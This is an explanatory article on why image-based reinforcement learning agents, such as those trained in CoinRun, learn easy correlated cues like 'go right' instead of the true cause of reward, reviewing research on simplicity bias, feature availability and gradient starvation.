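# Why reinforcement learning agents learn easy visual correlates of reward instead of its cause

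## How an agent learns from images, and what a correlated cue is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot. Nobody shows it the correct moves. From time to time it receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that whatever tended to come before high reward happens more often. Agents trained this way can learn to play video games from only the picture on the screen. They can also learn to respond to something that only accompanied reward during training, and these agents fail when it no longer does.

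CoinRun, a simple platform game, illustrates both. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it to measure how well agents handle new situations (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left, and a single coin sits at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character if it hits them. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching the coin. An attempt, or episode, ends when the character touches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

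### Observation, action, reward

At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in CoinRun is a picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. With three colour values per pixel, the picture consists of 12,288 numbers. The agent chooses an action, such as a jump or a step to the right, and the game returns the next picture and a reward, which is almost always zero. The pixels are not labelled as "coin" or "wall". The agent's neural network, in effect a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters, has to learn such distinctions during training, and it learns them only as far as they help it earn reward.

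The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Usually the network outputs a probability for each possible action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards in the episode, with later rewards counting for a little less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ was 0.999 in the CoinRun experiments. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. If the coin is worth 10, reaching it in 50 steps gives a return of about 9.5, and reaching it in 500 steps gives about 6.1.

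The value function $V(s)$ is the average return from situation $s$ onwards if the agent keeps to its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much higher the average return is after taking that action than $V(s)$. Suppose the character is standing in front of a saw. Jumping leads to an average return of 8, while walking on leads to death and a return of 0. If the current policy jumps seven times out of eight, the value is 7, the advantage of jumping is +1, and the advantage of walking on is −7.

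### How training changes the policy

Policy gradient methods work on the policy directly. They let the agent play for a while, estimate the advantage of every action it took, and shift the parameters $\theta$ in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The expression is an average over the $N$ recorded steps. The term $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy assigned to action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that makes this action more probable. Each step is weighted by its estimated advantage $A_i$. An action therefore becomes more probable in images like the one in which the agent took it if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

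The formula makes a rewarded action more probable in pictures like the one the agent saw, but it has no term for why the action was good. If every rewarding moment shows a coin beside a wall, the agent can learn "go right when there is a coin", "go right when there is a wall" or just "go right", because each of these rules makes the rewarded action more probable.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the variant that trained the CoinRun agents below. PPO reuses each batch of experience several times, and repeated steps on the same data can push the policy much too far. It therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one and removes the incentive to change it further once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and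 the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit.

The advantage itself has to come from somewhere, and PPO estimates it with a learned value function. For every step it computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation, less the value of the old one. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step turned out better than the value function predicted. The advantage estimate adds up this $\delta_t$ and the later ones, with shrinking weights. In CoinRun the reward is zero on every step except the one that touches the coin, so on all other steps $\delta_t$ only reflects a change in the value estimate. This has a consequence for cues: if the value function has come to rate the sight of the end wall highly, then a step that brings the wall into view counts as a good step, coin or no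 coin.

In Q-learning, the agent instead learns $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$, and picks the action with the highest value. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs one such value per action. Schulman and colleagues counted deep Q-learning among the leading methods of the time, strong on Atari-style games but without a comparable record on tasks such as robot control. Deep Q-learning has the same weakness as the policy gradient, because its target is also an amount of reward and doesn't identify the feature that produced it.

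### Levels and the generalization gap

An agent that plays the same stretch of a game repeatedly can memorise it, so CoinRun generates its levels by program. A level is one generated instance of the environment, with its own layout and appearance, and a random seed determines it completely. Researchers train agents on some levels and test them on others. The generalization gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the whole distribution of levels, which researchers estimate from a large sample of levels the agent has never seen.

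Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a fresh level every episode, for 256 million time steps each. These are the scores, out of 100, for the better of the two network designs that they ran through the whole series (the gap is the difference between the two columns before it):

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Gap |
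|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

An agent trained on a hundred levels mostly memorises them, while one trained on many thousands learns to play the game. Cobbe and others extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They recommended 500 training levels per game and found heavy overfitting in most of the games. In some games, the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agent played badly on both sets of levels.

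A gap near zero doesn't prove that the agent has understood the game, because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, and that generator always puts the coin at the far right. An agent could score 98 on new levels either by heading for the coin or by running right and bumping into it at the end.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a toy example of the same blind spot, using an image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) instead of an agent. They trained it to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.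 Geirhos and colleagues noted that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the picture, could not have learned this shortcut. Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as its training data.

### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right end beside a wall. Then, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with the stars, they moved the coin, placing it at a random reachable spot, and tested the agents without further training. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour was the same across ten training runs with different random seeds. Similarly, an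 agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

How often did the agent miss the coin? Here the raw figures mislead, because an agent that runs right will hit a good many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. That sounds half decent until one compares it with a script that only ever moved right, right and up, or right and down: the script got 55.50%. The authors thought that the difference of 3.63 points could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also watched the agent jump again and again at the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their company was presenting a remedy of its own in the same paper, so it had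 some interest in a weak standard agent, though the figures fit what others found.)

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it a little less often than this, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. Shah and colleagues ran the experiment independently for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also found that when the coin was in the middle of the level, the agent typically went to the end without it. Agents do better if the coin is sometimes placed elsewhere during training.

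### Cause, cue and shortcut

Researchers use different terms for this. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an intended objective from a behavioural one, while *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) refers to a true goal and a proxy goal. The terms below describe features of the scene instead, which avoids the question of whether a network has goals.

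The true cause is the feature that reward depends on, which in CoinRun is contact with the coin. A correlated cue is a feature that accompanies reward in training without producing it, such as the right end of the level or the wall there. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a correlated cue, for example "keep going right".

It is not always obvious which cue an agent has learned. "Go right" and "go to the wall" also coincide in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that its policy relied on direction. The value function, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those estimates. The policy and the value function shared a network and trained on the same experience,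 but came to depend on different cues.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, supplied two more terms, again for image classifiers. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data. An agent has no answer sheet, so the nearest equivalent is how reliably the feature goes with reward. By that measure the coin and the right end are level in CoinRun, since each goes with the reward in every training level. (Frame by frame the comparison is less even. The picture is a window around the character, so for much of a long level the coin is out of sight, while "right" is good advice almost throughout.)

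Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input, regardless of how predictive the feature is. A tall wall at the edge of the picture is plausibly more available than a small coin, and a constant tendency to move right hardly depends on the picture. Langosco and colleagues wrote that the shortcut "appears to be easier" to learn, but they were guessing from the outcome and had not measured this. Hermann and colleagues controlled availability and found that a classifier may favour the more available feature even when it is less predictive.

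### What decides which feature the agent learns

In training, then, the coin and the right end would both have earned the reward, and the agents ended up following the right end. Why that one? As late as May 2026, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that the field lacked a principled account of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments, before they proposed a method for predicting it. The existing explanations are of five kinds:

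1. The easier feature wins, because a network tends to settle on whatever it can extract from the pixels with the least work.
2. The feature learned first wins, because once it accounts for the reward there is little error left from which the network could learn the other.
3. The training levels cannot tell the cue from the cause, so nothing in the data favours the right rule and the choice falls to the biases of the network and the training method.
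4. The agent's own behaviour creates the correlation, because an agent that always takes the same route sees only the situations along that route, and in those the cue does go with reward.
5. The reward says too little, because one number at the end of hundreds of steps gives almost no indication of which step, or which thing on the screen, earned it.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and in CoinRun several probably do. But they give different reasons to expect a larger network to help or hurt, and different estimates of how many levels with a moved coin it would take to correct the agent's behavior. They also have different implications for whether anyone could have predicted before training that the agent would run right.

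## First explanation: the easier feature wins

Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, but training tends to produce simple ones. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Many consider it a strength, because a simple rule that fits the training data often fits new data too. But it may also explain why agents learn shortcuts. If a correlated cue and the true cause both predict the reward, and the cue can be detected with a simpler function, training will tend to produce a rule that uses the cue. The evidence in this section comes from classifiers trained on labelled examples, not from reinforcement learning agents.

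### The case for simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network may rely on the simplest feature alone. Their example is a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and fails only on polar bears. A rule based on shape would be right almost every time, but it is much more complicated.

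They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as that feature allows. Suppose the feature is a single number. If one class has the positive values and the other the negative ones, the boundary needs one cut. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, it needs four, so the feature is more complex, even though it predicts the label just as reliably.

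Shah and colleagues then trained several types of network on examples with 50 such numbers. One number needed a single cut and the other 49 needed four cuts each, but any one of the 50 was enough to get every label right. To find out whether a trained network used a number, they shuffled its values among the test examples so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced every network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex ones had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex numbers. When the researchers removed the simple number, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

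In one experiment, each picture showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, and shuffling the vehicles did not change their results. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

In the most surprising experiment, the simple feature predicted the right label only 95% of the time, while every complex feature, now with seven bands, always predicted it. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on new examples, though any complex feature could have given them 100%. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

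Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and a lot of noise. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature hardly move from their random starting values, even in very wide networks.

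All of this data is artificial. Researchers had planted the features themselves because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Extending the results from bands of numbers to backgrounds and textures requires assuming that the misleading features of real data are the simple ones, which Shah and colleagues called a hypothesis.

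Boundary pieces can't be counted for a texture, but *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used a measure that works for any feature a researcher can label. It tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify the feature from a network's inner activations before training, when the network's parameters were still random. The images combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to identify before training, followed by shape and then texture.

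They then trained the networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to read from the networks than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The losing feature was sometimes harder to read after training than before, even though it was just as predictive.

A second experiment, with strings of 32 binary digits, tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature instead of a more reliable one. Half of each string carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried one that requires an exclusive-or, a comparison between digits that no linear layer can make. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied on it when the easy feature was close to useless, but relied on the easy feature when that one matched the label 80% of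 the time. Reliability therefore affected which feature the network used, but less than it should have. It mattered more in the experiment with pictures. When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second went along with it only part of the time, the perfect one always became easier to read during training.

### Predictivity against availability

In these experiments the researchers chose an easy feature and a hard one but did not control how much they differed in ease. Three years later, Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's ease independently of its reliability.

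Their data starts from two hidden numbers per example: $z_s$, the potential shortcut, and $z_c$, the core feature, which plays the part of the true cause. The label is +1 or −1. Each hidden number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, and the class mean $\mu$ determines how often that guess is right. This is the predictivity:

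$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A class mean of 0 gives 50%, a mean of 1 gives about 84%, and a mean of 2 gives about 98%.

The network does not receive the hidden numbers. It receives 100 inputs, which mix the two:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in the input space, and the amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set availability. With $\alpha_s = 10$ and $\alpha_c = 1$, the shortcut moves the inputs ten times as much as the core feature does, but the amplification adds no information about the label. Nesting also changes availability. It passes a feature through one or more layers of a random network before the mixing, so the classifier has to undo those layers to recover it.

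Using the shortcut isn't necessarily a mistake, since the shortcut carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They fed both a grid of 900 points and computed each one's reliance, which is the degree to which its answers follow the sign of the shortcut $z_s$ minus the degree to which they follow the sign of the core feature $z_c$. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores +1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

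In one of their settings the core feature had a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two within each class. By the standard formula, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. But when the shortcut had 64 times the amplification, the trained networks leaned towards the shortcut. With equal predictivity the networks relied on the more available feature, and with enough amplification they relied on it even when it was the less predictive one. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also raised the bias. Linear networks showed little of it, while networks with the nonlinear units common in practice showed much more. (Depth added to it too, which bears on the later question of whether larger networks help.)

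### The formula and a worked example

Hermann and colleagues backed this up with a theory of very wide networks with one hidden layer. Learning in such a network approximates regression with a fixed neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a gradient step on one input changes the network's output on another. They multiplied the availability of one feature by a factor near 1 and calculated how much the learned function changed. If the function is more sensitive to the availability of feature 1 than to that of feature 2, the network relies more on feature 1.

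In a linear network the two sensitivities always come out equal. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones by zero, the difference is

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = C\,\left(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\right),$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the sensitivity to feature $i$, $a_i$ its availability, $\mu_i$ its class mean, and $C$ a positive number. The network relies more on the feature for which availability times class mean is larger.

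Take a weak feature with class mean 1 (predictivity about 84%) and a strong one with class mean 2 (about 98%), and give the strong one an availability of 1:

| Availability of the weak feature | Its product with the class mean | Product for the strong feature | The network relies more on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | the strong feature |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | the strong feature |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | neither |
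| 3 | 3 | 2 | the weak feature |

The weak feature wins once it is more than twice as available as the strong one, although it is wrong about one time in six and the strong one about one time in forty-four. If two features are equally predictive, the class means cancel and the more available feature always wins. In CoinRun, the coin and the right end of the level are roughly equally predictive.

The result assumes a very wide two-layer network, and its formula uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel. The formula also assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, which fits badly with the percentages in the example, because those belong to data with a variance of 1. (If the classes were such tight clusters, they would hardly overlap and both features would predict the class almost perfectly.) The difference between the sensitivities only appears in the ninth derivative,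 so the theory gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size. The experiments, which use ordinary networks and ordinary variance, find a bias in the same direction.

### Size on the screen

For pictures, Hermann and colleagues represented the two hidden numbers as the colours of two objects, a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature. Availability was the object's size in pixels. A ResNet-18, a widely used image network, relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. With an availability ratio of 4, this held even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

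A test with more natural pictures used birds in front of land or water. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. It recovered when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. The large size of backgrounds may be part of why image classifiers so often depend on them.

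A small feature can also be easy to learn, however. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed a single pixel in each training picture of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. All pictures in a category got the same colour at the same position, chosen to make the change large and nearly uniform across the category. A ResNet-18 trained on normal pictures recognised 94.01% of normal test pictures. One trained on the altered pictures recognised 15.56% of the same test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. Networks with quite different designs, including small vision transformers, did almost as badly.

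A single pixel covers the smallest possible area, but its signal is strong and always in the same place, so a network can read it without first having to locate it. Hermann and colleagues define amplification by a signal's strength as well as its extent, so their definition could include this case, but their test with circles and squares varied only extent. Fixed, consistent signals matter for agents because game screens are full of them, such as score counters and timers in a corner.

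### Which cue wins when all are equally good

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which feature a network uses when several predict the label equally well. In their training pictures of simple shapes, colour, size, shape and orientation all changed together, so each predicted the label perfectly. In the test pictures these features no longer changed together, so the network's answers showed which one it had followed.

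Colour was the dominant feature in all three of their network designs (a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer), across ten random starts of each. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost nothing else. The ResNet also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, scale took its place. Agents trained in mazes have also followed colour rather than shape, as discussed in the section on prediction.

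Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It can't be computed in general, so they approximated each cue's complexity by the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the pictures by that cue with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
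| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This is the order in which the ResNet relied on them. According to earlier theoretical work, the probability that a network with random parameters computes a function $f$ has an upper limit that falls exponentially with the complexity $K(f)$:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. If so, there are far more settings of the parameters that sort by colour than settings that sort by orientation, and training is more likely to end at one of them. To check, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already relied on a particular cue, disturbed their parameters at random, and trained them again on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had relied on colour returned to colour even after large disturbances. Those that had relied on shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour. Here, though, shape held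 out better than scale, so the match with the parameter counts isn't perfect.

The results were also less clear for photographs of faces. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three fully accounted for their answers. They probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled. With real images, one cannot be sure that the list of candidate cues is complete, which limits any attempt to predict which cue a network will rely on.

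A strong simplicity bias is not always harmful, even when conditions change. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) strengthened or weakened the bias in CLIP models, large networks trained on pictures paired with captions, by smoothing their units or rescaling some of their internal layers. They measured the bias by how strongly the output reacts to coarse patterns in a picture compared with fine detail. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on images from a different distribution than the training images, while models with a weaker bias held up better against images altered to deceive them. The early work of Shah and colleagues suggested that the bias would do harm in both cases. Whether it does presumably depends on whether the simplest feature is also misleading, as it was by design in their artificial datasets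 from 2020.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The most recent theoretical treatment is Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, where NTK stands for the neural tangent kernel. The kernel of a wide network has eigenfunctions, patterns of output over the inputs that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and under gradient descent with squared error, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks as

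$$e^{-\eta\lambda t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. Patterns with large eigenvalues are the ones the network learns fastest. Lim and colleagues define a feature as one of these patterns, which is a way round the lack of a definition that Morwani and colleagues had noted.

They then consider a linear network and training data that falls into clusters. In most examples the cue agrees with the label, as in a collection where 95% of the waterbirds are in front of water. These examples form large clusters, and the exceptions form small ones. Patterns that line up with the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues.

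Those patterns also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight of the pattern belonging to cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ the distance of its centre from the origin, and $\bar\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Say that a large cluster has 45% of the data and a small one 5%, and that both centres are at distance 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the large cluster counts for about two and a half times as much. With a variance of 0.001 they are 0.998 and 0.98, and the advantage has all but disappeared.

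Hermann and colleagues claim that linear networks are unbiased. Lim and colleagues trace that result to the assumption of small variance, which they call risky because real data is more spread out. With two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction, so changing the availability of a feature can only rescale the whole output. The 2023 measure of sensitivity ignores overall scale, so the two sensitivities must be equal.

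The two papers mean different things by bias, though. For Hermann and colleagues, it is a departure from the optimal classifier caused by availability. The weights in the 2026 formula are already the best a linear network can do under squared error, and they are unbalanced because the clusters have different numbers of examples. A fully trained linear model makes the same predictions whatever the scale of its inputs, if nothing penalises large weights, so the 2023 finding about amplification may well hold beyond its assumptions. But a network without nonlinear units can still learn a shortcut simply because most of the training data agrees with the cue.

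Lim and colleagues also propose a score for availability in real data:

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

The vector $g$ holds the label, +1 or −1, that a candidate feature gives each training example. $K$ is the network's kernel on those examples, and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ measures its overall size. The score is high when the feature gives the same label to examples that the network already treats alike, meaning that a training step on one changes the network's output on the others.

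On two standard datasets, the birds and a set of celebrity portraits, the shortcut scored higher than the true label in a pretrained ResNet-18. With a coloured patch as the cue, the score rose with the size of the patch, in line with the 2023 results on footprint. But the margins were small. For the birds, under the usual loss function, the shortcut scored 0.015 higher on average over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.045. The researchers had also identified the shortcut from the trained network's answers on the test set, so the score confirmed a shortcut they already knew about.

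The score failed in one experiment, in which Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The background matched the label 95% of the time, and the finished network mostly sorted the pictures by background, even though the background had scored lower than the true label throughout training. A second shortcut had raised the true label's score. Most of the pictures, 78% by the researchers' measure, showed land birds, so the network first learned to answer "land bird" every time, and the true label resembles that constant answer more than the background does.

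### What carries over to agents

An agent that plays from pixels usually has the same sort of network as these classifiers, with convolutional layers and ReLU units, and it is also trained by gradient descent. Hermann and Lampinen's measure needs only an untrained network and pictures in which the features of interest are labelled. It needs no rewards, so one could apply the same measure to an agent by testing how well a linear classifier can read the coin's position and the presence of the end wall from the network before training. None of the papers in this section includes this test.

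A network's starting parameters also affect which feature it relies on. Lim and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs when most cats were dark and most dogs were light. The network relied on colour when it started from random parameters, but mostly on the animal itself when it had first learned to classify a large collection of photographs that included cats and dogs. Agents like those in CoinRun start from random parameters, so they lack the advantage of this earlier training.

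The formulas are harder to apply to reinforcement learning because they describe a network that learns fixed labels from a fixed set of examples. An agent's targets are advantage estimates, which come partly from its own value function and change as that function learns. The images it sees also change with its policy, so the share of examples in which a cue and the reward occur together isn't fixed before training begins, and the 2026 result depends on that share. A separate question is how many exceptions it takes for a network to stop relying on a simple cue. A theory of learning as data compression offers an answer for classifiers.

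Finally, the CoinRun policy relied on direction. "Go right" is close to a constant answer, like "land bird" for every photograph, and hardly a feature of the picture. A constant answer is about as simple as a rule can get by any of the measures above, so this fits the first explanation well. It is also the kind of shortcut that made the availability score inaccurate, and CoinRun levels contain a visible cue as well, the wall.

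## Second explanation: the feature learned first stops the others from being learned

Simplicity bias concerns the solution a network ends up with, while a second explanation concerns the order in which it learns features. Networks learn from their errors, so if one feature already gives the right answer on an example, little error remains from which to learn the example's other features. Researchers call this gradient starvation. They developed the theory for classifiers, and the evidence from reinforcement learning agents is less direct.

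### How an example stops teaching

A classifier with two classes usually trains on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right label. The network computes a number $f$, the logit, and turns it into a probability with the function $p = \sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. Gradient descent then changes the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla f.$$

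The logit depends on every feature in the picture, so the factor $1-p$ scales the learning signal for all of them. It is 0.5 when the network is guessing and 0.01 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. If the network reaches 99% using colour alone, the learning signal for the shape in the same picture is a fiftieth of what it was at the start, however informative the shape is.

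Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the effect its name. They considered a class in which every example contains feature A and only a share $q$ of the examples also contains feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $c$. An example that contains only B then gets a probability of at most

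$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q\log\frac{c}{1-c}}}.$$

The proof compares the growth of two weights. Examples with both features increase both weights, while examples with only A increase only A's. B's weight therefore never exceeds $q$ times A's, and training stops as soon as A is strong enough by itself. These are the resulting limits for an example with only B, where 50% would be a guess:

| Share of examples that contain B | Training stops at 99% | Training stops at 99.99% |
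|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

The theorem requires strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran an experiment with an ordinary deep network. They brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. The network classified the altered pictures perfectly, including ones it had not seen in training, but got only 43.2% of the unaltered test pictures right, which is worse than guessing. They attributed this to how often each feature appears, because the brightness cue is in every picture and whiskers are not. But brightness is also very easy to detect, so the first explanation accounts for the result equally well.

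If the theorem carried over to agents, "go right" in CoinRun would correspond to A, and the coin, which is often off the screen, would correspond to B.

### Why a strong feature suppresses a weak one

Features can also compete when they are equally frequent. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied features of different strength in very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of the parameters. For each training example, they took the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters and multiplied it by the example's label, +1 or −1. They collected these vectors in a matrix and decomposed it as

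$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^\top.$$

Each row of $V^\top$ is a feature, which here means a direction in parameter space. The diagonal entry $s_j$ of $S$ is the strength of feature $j$, which is related to availability, and $U_{ij}$ is the amount of feature $j$ in example $i$. The network's response $z_j$ to feature $j$ is the sum over all examples $i$ of the network's output times the example's label times $U_{ij}$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing the strength of feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2.

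To find out when this happens, Pezeshki and colleagues followed a variable $\alpha_i$ for each example, which at the end of training equals the remaining error $1-p_i$. It changes according to

$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\alpha\, U S^2 U^\top\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The logarithm acts on each example separately, but the matrix $U S^2 U^\top$ links the examples. Take two examples, one containing mostly feature 1 and the other mostly feature 2, with a small overlap $\delta$. Multiplying out the matrix gives a link between them of

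$$\delta\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,\left(s_1^2 - s_2^2\right).$$

What the network learns about the stronger feature from the first example also reduces the error on the second, and the network needs that error to learn the weaker feature. This effect disappears if the examples share no features or if both features are equally strong. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the response to the weaker feature falls as the stronger one gains strength. Their proof covers only two features and a small overlap.

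An experiment with points in a plane illustrates the effect. The two classes formed interlocking crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network separated them along the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. The new boundary passed very close to the points, although a curved one would have left much more room. The network still did not learn a curved boundary with longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimizer or a different architecture.

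### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose is a small change to the loss. Instead of penalising large parameters, they penalise large logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f_i}\right) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i f_i^2.$$

With this penalty, $U$ and $S$ cancel out of the equation for $\alpha$, so each example's error changes independently of the others. This method is called spectral decoupling. Informally, the network can no longer become ever more confident through a single feature, so some error remains from which it can learn the other features.

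They tested it on standard image collections, with these accuracies:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal pictures | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, pictures altered to deceive the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Celebrity portraits, all | 94.61% | 91.64% |
| Celebrity portraits, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |

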